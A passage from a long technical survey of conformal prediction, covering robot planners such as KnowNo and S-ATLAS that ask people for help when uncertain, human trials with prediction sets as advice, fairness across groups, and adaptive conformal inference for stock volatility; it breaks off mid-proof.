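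A second version of the method aims to guarantee coverage separately for images where the classifier is reliable and images where it isn't. The guarantee weakens as the audit model puts more images in the wrong group. Coverage in a group can fall short by up to (1 + α) times the share of all images misplaced, divided by the group's share of all images. If the unreliable group contains 10% of all images and the audit model misplaces 2% of all images, the shortfall at α = 0.1 can reach 1.1 × 0.02/0.10, or 22 percentage points. This lowers the guaranteed coverage for that group from 90% to 68%. This is a worst case, but the bound is loosest for small groups of hard images, which are the ones a monitor is meant to find. Zhou and colleagues say the main limitation when labels are very scarce is the quality of the audit model, and they leave continually shifting data streams to future work.

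## A robot that asks for help when several actions remain possible

Unlike an image classifier, a robot that takes instructions in ordinary language has no fixed list of answers to choose from, and it acts on its answer, so a mistake can do physical damage. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, a planner that uses the size of the prediction set to decide whether the robot acts or asks a person a question. In the main example, a person asks the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are both on the counter. The metal one could damage the microwave or start a fire.

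### From an instruction to a set of actions

KnowNo's planner is a large language model, a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. KnowNo turns planning into a multiple-choice question instead of scoring each proposed action by the probability the model gives to the whole sentence. That probability is a product with one factor per token, so longer sentences tend to score lower regardless of meaning.

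1. The model receives a text that lists the objects in view, the instruction, and worked examples from other scenes. It writes four different next steps, such as "put the plastic bowl in the microwave".
2. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the order.
3. The program asks the model which option is correct and reads off the probability of each of the five letters as the next token.
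4. The prediction set keeps every option whose probability is at least 1 − q. Here q is the calibrated threshold on the THR score, 1 minus the option's probability.
5. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it shows the set to a person.

Suppose the model gives 0.48 to the plastic bowl and 0.41 to the metal one, and an option needs at least 0.2 to enter the set. Both bowls enter, so the robot asks which one the person means. Under the fifth step, the robot also asks when the set is empty. KnowNo therefore avoids the problem THR had on damaged photographs, where empty sets triggered no warning.

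The multiple-choice format makes the prediction sets much smaller and the robot's requests for help less frequent. In simulated tasks with vague numbers ("a few blocks") and α = 0.15, the robot asked for help in 79% of trials, with an average of 2.17 options per set. When Ren and colleagues scored whole sentences instead, it asked in every trial, with 4.06 options per set.

### How coverage becomes task success

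If the set contains one action, the robot takes it. If it contains several, the robot asks a person, who chooses the right action or halts the robot if the right action isn't in the set. The robot therefore fails only when the set lacks the right action. This happens with probability at most α, so the robot succeeds with probability at least 1 − α.

The coverage guarantee carries over to task success only if the person always picks correctly from the set, the text describes the scene accurately, and the robot can physically carry out the chosen action.

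The theorem bounds only the combined probability of two kinds of failure. If the set contains several actions but not the right one, the robot asks for help, the person halts it, and nobody gets hurt. If the set contains a single wrong action, the robot carries it out without asking and puts the metal bowl in the microwave.

Ren and colleagues calibrate on 400 scenarios. To guard against an unlucky calibration set, they lower the working error rate until at least 99% of possible calibration sets would reach the target coverage. The Beta distribution of coverage determines the size of this correction. For a target of 85%, the working error rate drops from 0.15 to about 0.11, and the threshold moves from the 341st smallest of the 400 scores to the 357th. This makes the prediction sets somewhat larger, so the robot asks more questions. Labelling the 400 scenarios took about an hour and a half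 for one-step tasks and about four hours for multi-step tasks.

The choice of α can decide whether the robot asks at all. Suppose half of all requests are clear and the model gets them right with near certainty. The other half say "the drawer" when there are two, people mean each drawer equally often, and the model always gives 0.51 to the top one and 0.49 to the middle one. At α = 0.2 both drawers enter the set, so the robot asks about every ambiguous request and always succeeds. At α = 0.3 an option needs 0.51 to enter. The robot then never asks, opens the wrong drawer in a quarter of all tasks, and still beats its 70% target. (These numbers are invented.)

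In one of the kitchen tests, a person asked the robot to put the soda in the drawer. The prediction set held only the top drawer, which happened to be what the person wanted. Ren and colleagues attribute this single-option set to the model's bias towards top drawers. If the person had meant the middle drawer, the model would have received the same text and the set would have been the same.

### Plans with several steps

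Many tasks require several decisions, and one cannot simply pool the steps into a calibration set because steps within a task depend on each other. What the robot does at the first step changes what it sees at the second. High coverage at each step also does not ensure high coverage over the whole task. If each set contained the right action 95% of the time and misses were independent, all ten sets in a ten-step plan would contain the right action only about 60% of the time.

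KnowNo treats the whole task as one calibration case. For each calibration scenario, a person supplies the correct action at every step, and the scenario's score is the highest score among its steps. If the model gives the correct actions in a three-step scenario probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.7, the score is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. KnowNo then computes the threshold q from the 400 scenario scores as before.

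On a new task, the robot can't compute the worst step in advance because it hasn't seen the later steps. But the lowest of several probabilities is at least 1 − q exactly when all of them are, so the robot applies the same threshold at each step. All its sets then contain the correct action in exactly those tasks whose worst step meets the threshold.

The guarantee holds even though the robot's actions affect its later inputs. The calibration sequences record what the robot sees when every earlier action was correct. For a new task, the sequence of situations the robot would meet if it made no mistakes comes from the same distribution, so with probability at least 1 − α every correct action in it passes the threshold. In that case, the first set contains the correct action, the robot or the person picks it, and the robot reaches the second situation in the sequence. The same holds at each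 later step. The robot can leave this sequence only if a set omits the correct action, and the task then already counts as a failure, so the proof doesn't need to cover later steps.

Exchangeability must still hold between tasks. If the robot's behavior changes what people later ask of it, the argument no longer applies. The construction also makes the robot more cautious at easy steps, because the threshold depends on the hardest step of each task, which tends to be harder in longer tasks.

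Some requests have several acceptable answers, such as "bring me a cola" when there is a Coke and a Pepsi. For these requests, calibration uses the acceptable option to which the model gives the highest probability. The proof for multi-step tasks also requires the helper to choose that option, so Ren and colleagues show people the options ranked by the model's probabilities and ask them to choose the first acceptable one.

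### Less help at the same success rate

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with several planners that lack a guarantee. The closest competitor, Simple Set, adds options from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds 1 − α, much like APS without calibration. Ensemble Set does the same but replaces each option's probability with how often the model chooses it across 20 differently worded prompts. Another planner asks the model for a set of plausible options, and one more asks it to say whether it is "certain" or "uncertain".

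In simulation, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls in response to requests that were vague about names, numbers or positions. With a target of 85% and 200 trials per setting, KnowNo stayed closest to the target overall. Ensemble Set did well at some settings but needed 20 times the computation. It also sometimes gave the correct option no votes, which changing the threshold cannot fix.

Two tests used real robots. In the first, an arm sorted toy food by a person's tastes, which the prompt only partly described. This test used α = 0.25 and ran 50 trials each for KnowNo and Simple Set. In the second, a mobile robot did one-step chores in an office kitchen with α = 0.15. Simple Set doesn't hit a chosen success rate, so Ren and colleagues first tuned its α in simulation until its plans were right as often as KnowNo's.

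| Test and planner | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Mean set size | Decisions with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food sorting, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 1.72 | 58% |
| Food sorting, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 2.04 | 72% |
| Food sorting, no help | 41% | 38% | n/a | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 2.22 | 67% |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 2.38 | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | n/a | 0% |

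KnowNo asked for help 14 percentage points less often than Simple Set in both tests. Across all the experiments, Ren and colleagues reported a reduction of 10 to 24%, with the largest reduction where instructions were most ambiguous. The robots still often needed help, and in the food test KnowNo asked at least one question in 92% of trials.

The kitchen robot planned correctly 87% of the time, above its 85% target, but completed only 76% of its tasks because its grasping and placing worked about 86% of the time. The guarantee covers only the plan, so an 85% target does not mean the robot will complete 85% of its tasks.

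KnowNo's overall success and help rates don't show whether the robot asked at the right moments. A robot that asked for help in a random 67% of the kitchen tasks, always got a correct answer, and otherwise followed the model's top option would plan correctly in 0.67 + 0.33 × 0.62 = 87% of tasks, the same as KnowNo. The random robot has an advantage in this comparison because its helper can name any action, while KnowNo's helper sees about two options and halts the robot if the right one is absent. If KnowNo's failures were mostly halts, its single-action sets were reliable and set size was a good signal of when to ask. If the failures were all wrong single-action sets, the robot erred on about 39% of the tasks it did alone, no better than the model's 38% error rate over all tasks. Only the error rate among single-action sets would settle the question.

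These tests used PaLM 2-L, a language model that is now long out of date. Replacing it with GPT-3.5 showed how the guarantee behaves when the model changes. GPT-3.5 was biased towards the letters D and E over A and B regardless of content. Its kitchen plans were still correct 87% of the time, but because of the bias the robot asked for help in 86% of tasks.

### New tasks, fallible helpers and missing options

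The same program generated the calibration and test scenarios by drawing objects, goals and phrasings at random from lists. Situations in a home are less regular. Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could collect its calibration scenarios by interacting with its future user, which would help until the user's requests change. Adding to the calibration set later is difficult because the robot receives the right answer only when it asks. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) extends online conformal prediction to experts who give feedback only occasionally.

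Helpers get tired and make mistakes, which Ren and colleagues list among the main limits of their method. In the kitchen test, the robot asked for help and the set contained the right action in 54% to 67% of tasks. If the helper chose wrongly in one in ten of these cases, the share of correct plans would fall from 87% to between 80% and 82%, below the target. Separate experiments study how accurately people choose from prediction sets. In a plan with several steps, a wrong answer also puts the robot in situations that no calibration sequence contains.

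The right action may be missing from the model's four suggestions. "An option not listed here" is then the correct answer, and if it enters the set, the person names the action. The robot also has to ask when this is the only option in the set, because it has no action to take. This keeps the guarantee intact, but if it happens often, the planner mostly forwards questions to people. Wang, He and Kantaros (2024), in *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*, measured how often the suggestions include a valid action when one model plans for a whole team. GPT-3.5 wrote four joint actions at each step, and at least one was valid in 95% of steps for a single robot, 85% for two robots, 48% for three and 20% for ten. Generating up to ten options barely helped the team of three.

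### Teams of robots

To avoid scoring every combination of actions, the planner S-ATLAS has the robots decide one after another. Each robot chooses from a fixed list of 28 actions, such as going to the fridge or grabbing the kettle, and its prompt includes what the earlier robots have chosen. Two robots then need 2 × 28 = 56 scores per step instead of the 28 × 28 = 784 that a joint choice requires. Calibration works as in KnowNo, but over a longer sequence. A task with 3 robots and 9 steps is a chain of 27 decisions, and the worst decision determines the task's calibration score. Each robot gets its own prediction set, so a person can see which robot is unsure.

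In 110 simulated household tasks for teams of 1 to 15 robots, with GPT-3.5 as the planner, S-ATLAS produced correct plans 94.6% of the time at a 90% target and 96.6% at a 95% target. The robots asked for help on 4.4% and 8.1% of decisions, respectively. With Llama 2-7b, a weaker model, they asked for help on 25% and 40%. In a two-robot comparison at a 90% target, S-ATLAS with Llama 2-7b had a help rate of 29% and took 3 minutes to plan, while a version of KnowNo that scored joint actions had a help rate of 88% and took 23 minutes.

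These tests drew 30 fresh calibration sequences for each test scenario, which is exactly the setting the marginal guarantee covers. A team in the field would reuse one calibration set for months, so KnowNo's correction for an unlucky set would be useful.

S-ATLAS also lets an unsure robot turn to its teammates before asking a person for help. The robots choose again in a different order and go ahead if every prediction set now contains only one action. In one test, a robot could not decide whether to go to the water bottle or to the closed fridge that held it. When another robot chose first, its set contained only the fridge. Changing the order resolved two of five such cases.

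I doubt that the guarantee fully holds when the robots are reordered. Wang and colleagues argue that it does because the order of the robots can vary in the calibration sequences too. That argument applies to an order picked at random, but the robots keep whichever order produces singletons, and the calibration involved no such selection. The first order might give a set of two actions that includes the right one, and the second might give a singleton with the wrong action, which the robots would then accept. The success rates above come from runs without reordering, so they don't show whether the guarantee holds with it.

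### Planners from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has tried to reduce the number of questions by changing the model. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) fine-tuned a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, on 4,000 simulated missions in a grid world with six possible actions. They added a penalty that applies when the prediction set contains the right action and at least one other. The penalty does not apply when the right action is missing, so the model first learns to include the right action and only then to exclude the others.

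Before this training, the model was confidently wrong, every set held all six actions, and the robot asked for help at every step. At a 95% success target, ordinary further training cut the help rate to 12.7% of steps, and the penalty cut it to 9.7%. Most of the reduction therefore came from making the model better at the task. The penalty also raised the share of missions without any questions from 41% to 50%. Both versions succeeded in 98.7% of missions, well above the target, so some of the remaining questions were not needed to meet it.

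The same models then ran 80 missions in a new setting with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars, using the same threshold. The success rate was 98.1% with the penalty and 95.1% without, and the robot asked for help no more often than before. This is encouraging, but the test was mild because the four types of mission were unchanged and the grid was smaller (3 by 5 squares instead of 6 by 6), which may have made the missions easier.

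Agents that follow written directions through photographed buildings are a harder test. At each step, they choose between neighbouring viewpoints and stopping. Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP*, first calibrated on pooled single steps, and the sets fell short of their coverage target in most settings because most steps are easy. Easy steps have scores close to zero, which puts the threshold close to zero too. At α = 0.3, the APS and RAPS sets of two navigation models never held more than the top action, so an alarm based on set size would never have gone off.

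They switched to one worst-step score per route, as in KnowNo, and divided each score by 2 minus the probability of the top action, which makes the threshold up to almost twice as high at steps where the model is unsure. When calibration and test routes came from the same pool, the share of routes covered at every step was within 0.2 percentage points of the target on average. When they calibrated in buildings the models knew and tested in new ones, that share fell below the target, although average per-step coverage still met it. Someone who checked only per-step coverage would have missed this problem, which matters to a traveller because arriving depends on the whole route.

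Their final method replaces every empty set with the model's top action, so the agent loses that warning and walks on without asking.

A larger prediction set doesn't distinguish an ambiguous request from a task beyond the model's ability. The user can quickly clarify an ambiguous request, but may not know the right action either when the task is beyond the model. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, lists work from 2024 that separates these two causes, along with newer planners that revise a plan against explicit assumptions or combine the uncertainty of single steps with that of the whole trajectory.

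## People who receive prediction sets as advice

KnowNo's guarantee assumes a helper who always picks the right action when the set contains it. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two kinds of people, only one of whom meets this assumption. An expert verifier recognises the right answer whenever the set contains it, however long the set is. A random guesser picks a label from the set at random, so a set of five labels that includes the answer gives them a one-in-five chance of being right. The verifier's accuracy therefore depends only on coverage, while the guesser's also depends on set size. Real people fall somewhere between the two, and experiments can measure where.

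### Conformal sets against lists of three

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a preregistered randomised trial with 450 paid participants. Each participant did one of three tasks:

- name one of 20 kinds of everyday object, photographed from an awkward angle and shown for 0.22 seconds
- choose one of 10 emotions for a comment from the website Reddit
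- choose one of 20 types (athlete, company, body of water) for a name highlighted in a Wikipedia sentence

In each task, 50 people got no advice, 50 got the model's three most probable labels, and 50 got a RAPS prediction set. The researchers set α to the miss rate of the three-label lists on the calibration data, so the two kinds of advice had about the same coverage. Participants could choose any label, even one outside the set, and saw the right answer after each reply.

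The table gives the gains in accuracy as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' means divided by the typical spread between individuals. The 95% intervals are approximate and are calculated from d and the group size of 50.

| Task | Mean size of conformal sets | Coverage of conformal sets | Coverage of three-label lists | Gain over three labels | Gain over no advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
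| Objects | 1.68 | 94.1% | 95.0% | 0.5 (0.1 to 0.9) | 0.8 (0.4 to 1.2) |
| Emotions | 2.49 | 91.8% | 94.4% | 0.4 (0.0 to 0.8) | 1.0 (0.6 to 1.4) |
| Names | 1.82 | 98.2% | 98.3% | 0.7 (0.3 to 1.1) | 1.0 (0.6 to 1.4) |

People were more accurate with conformal sets than with the lists in all three tasks (one-sided p ≤ 0.02). In the emotion task, mean accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with lists, a difference of 3.7 points (95% interval roughly 0 to 7).

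In the emotion task, the three-label lists contained the right label 94.4% of the time. Someone who always recognised the right label when it was listed would have scored 94%, and someone who picked from the list at random would have scored 31%. Participants scored 55%, which is closer to the random score. With conformal sets, at least 32% of all answers were wrong even though the set contained the right label. Emotions are partly a matter of opinion, which makes this an unfavourable case, but a robot that relied on such helpers would fall far short of its target. The model's own top label was right 67.2% of the time, better than people did with its sets. The same was true of the name task, but people beat the model at naming objects.

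The trial doesn't show that participants read set size as a warning. As Cresswell and colleagues point out, conformal sets are shorter on average than the lists, and they also vary in size. In a follow-up with 50 new participants, the emotion sets averaged 2.77 labels instead of 2.49, and accuracy was 56.9%. People did about equally well on sets of a given size in both versions, and the longer version just had fewer singletons. Across the main trial, the advantage of the group shown conformal sets over the other groups was greatest on singletons. People took longer on inputs with large sets, but so did those who never saw a set, probably because those inputs were harder.

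### Unfamiliar images and sets of ninety labels

Large sets are much more common when there are 1,000 possible labels and the images are unfamiliar. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) studied this setting in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, a preregistered experiment that recruited 600 participants and analysed data from 599. Each person labelled 16 ImageNet photographs and could search the full list of labels. One group had no advice. The other groups saw the network's top label with its probability, its top ten labels with their probabilities, or a RAPS set with a 95% coverage target.

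Twelve of the 16 photographs had severe artificial blur, snow or frost. Zhang and colleagues called an image hard if the network gave its true label a probability below about 49%. They then split the easy and hard images by set size. Each combination had ten test images. The table gives accuracy in percent, with 95% intervals from a Bayesian model; a dash marks a value that appears only in a chart.

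| Images | Mean set size | No advice | Top label | Top ten | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, hard, smaller sets | 8.0 | – | 55.6 (47.2–63.7) | 64.5 (56.4–71.7) | 74.2 (66.5–81.3) |
| Distorted, easy | 5.0 and 28.1 | – | 89.6 (85.5–93.4) | 85.7 (81.0–89.6) | 79.5 (75.1–83.6) |
| Distorted, hard, smaller sets | 30.1 | 23.6 (19.3–27.6) | 16.9 (13.5–20.7) | 36.3 (31.4–41.3) | 45.1 (41.0–51.6) |
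| Distorted, hard, larger sets | 90.8 | 52.2 (47.0–57.7) | 40.9 (36.1–46.0) | 30.1 (25.3–34.4) | 51.1 (45.9–56.5) |

On easy images, people with sets did no better than people with the shorter displays, and sometimes did worse. The network's top label was right for every easy distorted image, yet people who saw a set gave a different answer about a fifth of the time. On hard ordinary images, people with sets got 74% right when the sets averaged 8 labels and 53% when the sets averaged 51.5.

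The hard distorted images had about 60 labels per set on average. Sets helped most on the half of these images with smaller sets, which still had 30 labels. On the other half, people with sets of about 91 labels did no better than people with no advice. They still beat the groups that saw one or ten labels, because those displays usually lacked the right answer and made people less accurate. In the half with smaller sets, the top label was wrong on all ten images, and seeing it lowered accuracy from 23.6% to 16.9%. This is the experiment's closest evidence on how a wrong singleton affects people.

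Coverage was also higher on the test images than in the pools they came from. The sets contained the right label for 38 of the 40 distorted test images, which matches the 95% target. In the full pools of 25,000 images, coverage was 91% with defocus blur, 86% with snow, 76% with frost, 73% with zoom blur and 72% with glass blur. The gains therefore apply when coverage stays near its target despite the shift. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether large sets help people when it doesn't.

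### Advice a person may ignore, and sets they must choose from

Participants in both trials could reject the set, but a system can instead require people to choose from it. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) compared the two designs with 2,751 participants, who sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories. The strict version required people to pick a label from the set, while the lenient version also let them choose "Other" and name any label. If a set was empty, both versions allowed all 16 labels.

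The strict version gave higher accuracy at every competitive value of α. This is probably because choosing a label outside the set helps only when the right label is missing from the set and the person then finds it. If the set contains the right label, any choice outside it is an error.

When people must choose from the prediction set, their accuracy equals coverage multiplied by the share of right choices among the sets that contain the answer. People in this study got 76% right on their own, so with 95% coverage they must choose correctly from 80% of those sets to match that. With 80% coverage they must choose correctly from 95% of them, and below 76% coverage the restriction can't help on average. A higher α makes the sets smaller and choosing easier, but more sets then miss the answer.

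Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez search for the best α by watching people use the system. A calibration set of m cases yields only m different thresholds, but testing each one separately would take many answers. They assume that someone who picks the right label from a set would also pick it from any smaller set that still contains it. A person who succeeds with one threshold would then also succeed with every stricter one that keeps the right label in the set, and fail with every stricter one that removes it. The method always tests the middle of the thresholds whose outcome is still unknown, so each answer settles at least half of them. With the study's 120 calibration images, a round takes about 7 answers instead of 120. Nobody can verify the assumption directly, because it concerns what the same person would have done with a different set. A weaker version, that people do better on average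 with smaller sets, held except on very easy images.

When people may choose only from the prediction set, they get every case wrong where the set misses the correct answer, even if they knew it. Suppose α = 0.1 and the set misses in 100 of 1,000 cases. If a person who is right 76% of the time alone is equally accurate on those 100 cases, the restriction turns 76 right answers into wrong ones, though it may correct more errors in the other cases. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, count right answers turned wrong as harm. They limit how often this happens by using conformal risk control, an extension of conformal prediction that bounds the average of a chosen loss instead of the miss rate. Using answers from two studies with people, the researchers found a trade-off between accuracy and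 harm.

Distribution shift lowers the accuracy people can reach when they must choose from the prediction set. On the glass-blur pool, coverage was 72%, so nobody restricted to the set could exceed 72% accuracy, however easy the images were to recognize. People who receive the set as advice can still choose a label outside it.

Conformal sets may also be the wrong sets to restrict people to. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) proves that for many data distributions, no conformal predictor can produce the sets that make people most accurate. Suppose a classifier gives "fox" a probability of 0.5, "wolf" 0.3 and "cat" 0.2, and these probabilities are correct. The person choosing from the set can't tell foxes from wolves but always recognises a cat. THR, APS and RAPS all add labels from the most probable down, so they can offer fox alone (50% accuracy), fox and wolf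 (40%), or all three (60%). The best set is fox and cat, which gives 70%.

### What the guarantee tells a person

In the emotion task, participants given conformal sets read "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of", followed by the labels. The guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average across comments, but a participant will naturally apply the 92% to the comment on the screen. Zhang and colleagues say it is unclear whether people misunderstand coverage the way they often misunderstand confidence intervals.

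One partial reply is that participants chose from the conformal sets in 95%, 92% and 99% of cases in the three tasks, close to the stated coverage of 94%, 92% and 98%. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that variable set size may help people see when to trust a set. But people who chose outside the set 8% of the time may not have done so in the 8% of cases where it lacked the right answer, and participants saw the right answer after every trial, so they could have learned the rate from experience. Another partial reply is to make it more accurate to apply the stated coverage to a single case. On ordinary images, Zhang and colleagues' sets had coverage between 95% and 98% in every size band they report, so the stated figure was about right for both small and large sets, but this approach fails under distribution shift.

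A person who correctly understands the guarantee may still not know how to act on it. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) compares prediction sets with calibrated probabilities, which match how often each label is right. With these probabilities, a person can weigh each outcome by its likelihood and choose the action with the best average result. A prediction set doesn't show which of its labels are more likely, so the best way to use it is not fully defined.

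The same prediction set can support opposite decisions, depending on whether its reader allows for the chance that it is wrong. Suppose a doctor can send a patient home, with a loss of 0 if the patient is healthy and 100 if they are ill, or treat them, with a loss of 5 either way. The prediction set contains only "healthy", and α is 0.1. If the doctor assumes the set is correct and guards against the worst outcome in it, they send the patient home. If they allow for a 10% chance that the set is wrong, the average loss from sending the patient home could be 10, so they treat.

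Recent theoretical work tries to establish which decision rule is justified. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) examines what kind of guarantee would justify choosing the action whose prediction set has the least bad worst outcome. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) minimises the expected loss under the least favourable distribution consistent with coverage, and derives the best decision rule and the best sets to use with it. This answers the objection for an ideal decision-maker who knows the losses, but it doesn't show how a hurried doctor would use a set of three diagnoses.

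### Unequal gains between groups

Average gains can hide losses on particular classes. In the object task, participants given conformal sets tended to do worse than people without advice on classes where the model was weak, such as bandages, batteries and buckets. If the classes were groups of patients, this would be a serious fairness problem.

The usual remedy is a separate threshold for each group, so that all groups have equal coverage. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested this remedy in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, using preregistered randomised trials on three tasks. Participants received no advice, ordinary conformal sets, sets with equal coverage across groups, or sets built for a chosen average size. The researchers measured unfairness as the largest difference between groups in accuracy gained over people without advice. Ordinary sets helped some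 groups more than others, and sets with equal coverage widened the gap.

Their explanation is that people's accuracy depends more on set size than on coverage. To equalise coverage, the method must enlarge the sets for the group the model finds hard and shrink them for the easy group. In an invented example, both groups do equally well without advice. Before coverage is equalised, the easy group gets sets of two labels with 95% coverage, and the hard group gets sets of three with 85%. Afterwards both have 90% coverage, with one label for the easy group and four for the hard group. For verifiers, who pick the correct label whenever it is in the set, the accuracy gap between the groups falls from 10 points to zero. For guessers, who pick from the set at random, it rises from 19 points to 67.5.

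Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalising set size instead, which was associated with smaller gaps between groups in their trials. But the hard group's sets then omit the right answer more often. This may be acceptable when the sets are only advice, since people can choose an answer outside the set. It is harder to defend when people must choose from the set, because no group's accuracy can then exceed its coverage.

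### Set size as an alarm

People answered every case in all these experiments, so none tested using set size to decide when to involve a person. Medical researchers already propose this use. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC* describes a lung cancer prototype in which an ambiguous set means that the measurements don't settle the question. The patient should then get closer monitoring or further tests, with no change in treatment. In *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio*, a set with both labels suggests a retest, while a singleton supports a quicker decision. The method counts each patient, not each cough, as one calibration case, much as KnowNo counts each whole task as one.

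A trial would be needed to show whether clinicians who follow such rules catch more errors, but Zhang and colleagues' image counts show what to expect from the sets alone. The table gives the results of accepting singletons and flagging everything else in each pool of 25,000 images. The figures are approximate because they count every singleton whose true label has a probability below about 49% as wrong. On ordinary images, this approximation agrees with the coverage the researchers report for singletons.

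| Images | Images flagged | Network errors flagged | Error rate among singletons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44% | 88% | 4% |
| Defocus blur | 80% | 97% | 7% |
| Snow | 77% | 95% | 12% |
| Frost | 84% | 93% | 26% |
| Glass blur | 90% | 97% | 20% |

The alarm catches most errors, even on badly damaged images, because these RAPS sets grow under distortion. But it does so by flagging most images, and the singletons it lets through become much less reliable. About a quarter of singletons are wrong on images with frost, compared with 4% on ordinary photographs.

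Whether an alarm helps depends on how well the person handles the flagged cases. In Cresswell and colleagues' first trial, people without advice also did worse on inputs with larger sets, so an alarm would send them the cases they find hardest. Zhang and colleagues' hard distorted images included a group of ten with about 91 labels per set. Unaided people were right on these 52% of the time, however, while the network's top label was right on only one of the ten. Showing people the sets did not improve their accuracy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may be better to withhold predictions for such images, in which case set size would serve only as a signal to hand over the case. With so few images, the result could owe much to the particular photographs.

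Feliren and colleagues simulated the full procedure with their navigation agents. When a set exceeded a size limit, the simulator replaced the agent's choice with the right action. THR and APS gave almost the same results at each risk level. A higher α produced more singletons, which could raise the success rate for a similar number of requests for help but lowered the maximum number the agent could make. The simulated helper knew the goal and the complete map, so it never made the mistakes that people made in the trials above. The researchers varied the size limit on the same buildings they reported results for, so the results don't show how a limit chosen in advance would perform.

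## Forecasting stock volatility through the 2008 crisis

The methods so far set a threshold from labelled cases and then mostly work without further labels. Anyone who forecasts how much a share price will move tomorrow learns the true value a day later and can use it to correct the next forecast. Gibbs and Candès (2021) designed adaptive conformal inference (ACI) for data streams like this. ACI lowers its working error level after each miss and raises it after each hit, and it needs no assumption about how the data change.

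### A forecast that failed on Fannie Mae

Gibbs and Candès define a stock's volatility on a given day as the square of its return. A stock that opens 2% above the previous day's opening price has a return of 0.02 and a volatility of 0.0004. They forecast volatility with GARCH(1,1), a standard model in economics. Its forecast for each day is the sum of a constant, a fraction of the previous day's squared return, and a fraction of the previous day's forecast, so a large price move raises the forecasts for some time afterwards. They refit the model every day on the last 1,250 trading days, about five years.

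The nonconformity score is the distance between the actual and the forecast volatility, divided by the forecast. If q is the 90th percentile of the last 1,250 scores, the prediction set runs from 1 − q to 1 + q times the forecast. For returns that follow the model exactly, q is about 1.7. A squared return can't be negative, so the set then runs from zero to 2.7 times the forecast.

Gibbs and Candès compared two versions, both with a target error rate of α = 0.1. The fixed version kept the error level at 0.1 throughout, and the other adjusted it with ACI. The fixed version still refit the model and replaced the oldest calibration score every day. Gibbs and Candès plotted coverage over moving windows of 500 days, and for four stocks the fixed version's coverage strayed far from 90%. On Fannie Mae, the American mortgage finance company, it failed to cover the volatility of the 2008 financial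 crisis. ACI's coverage stayed within the range that independent misses at a 10% rate would produce.

Gibbs and Candès examined 12 stocks and plotted these four because the fixed version clearly failed on them. ACI did well on all 12, so leaving out the other eight hides no failure of ACI, but it makes the fixed version's failures look more common than they were.

The 500-day window could also make a short run of failures hard to notice in these plots. If every interval failed for two weeks (ten trading days), two-year coverage would fall by only 1.8 percentage points, and chance alone moves it by about 1.3 points (one standard deviation).

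Updating the calibration scores daily was too slow because each day replaced only one of the 1,250 scores in the window. Suppose a crisis begins and each new score is larger than every earlier one. After 50 trading days, the window holds 50 crisis scores and 1,200 old ones. The threshold is the 1,125th smallest score, which is only the 94th percentile of the old scores. The interval has barely grown, and it has missed on all 50 days.

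Gibbs and Candès ran a second test on the 2020 US presidential election, predicting Joe Biden's vote in about 3,000 counties. They ordered the counties by time zone to imitate how results arrive. The fixed version's coverage dropped sharply when the time zone changed, while ACI's coverage stayed near 90%.

### How the working level moves

Let α(t) be the working level on day t. The prediction set uses the 1 − α(t) quantile of the recent scores, so a lower working level gives a wider interval. If the data have shifted, a working level of 0.1 no longer produces misses 10% of the time, but some other level usually does, and ACI searches for that level.

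Write M(a) for the probability of a miss at working level a. If M(α(t)) is above α, the level should fall, and if it is below α, the level should rise. A natural correction is α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − M(α(t))), where γ is a small positive number called the step size. Nobody knows M, but the day's outcome is an estimate of it. Let miss(t) be 1 if the interval missed and 0 if it didn't. Its expected value is M(α(t)), so one can put it in M's place:

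α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − miss(t)).

With α = 0.1 and Gibbs and Candès's step size of γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working level by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005. One miss offsets nine hits, so the level stays the same on average when 10% of days are misses.

If the level falls below 0, the set contains every possible value, and if it rises above 1, the set is empty. A run of 22 misses lowers the level from 0.1 to 0.001, and a 23rd lowers it to −0.0035, so the next interval has no upper limit. That interval can't miss, so the level rises by 0.0005 a day and reaches zero after seven days, when the interval becomes finite again. Getting from zero back to 0.1 takes 200 hits in a row.

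Gibbs and Candès chose a step size of 0.005 because it gave fairly stable working levels that still responded to shifts. Larger values also protected against the shifts in their data, and very small ones made ACI behave like the fixed version. They also tried replacing the latest outcome with a weighted average of past misses. The results were almost identical, though the level moved more smoothly.

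### The long-run bound

The first part of the proof shows that the working level stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Each step changes the level by less than γ, so a level that drops below zero from zero or above lands above −γ. The set then contains every possible outcome, so the next outcome is a hit and the level rises. The same argument gives the upper bound. When the level is above 1, the set is empty, so the next outcome is a miss and the level falls.

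The second part adds up the updates. After T days,

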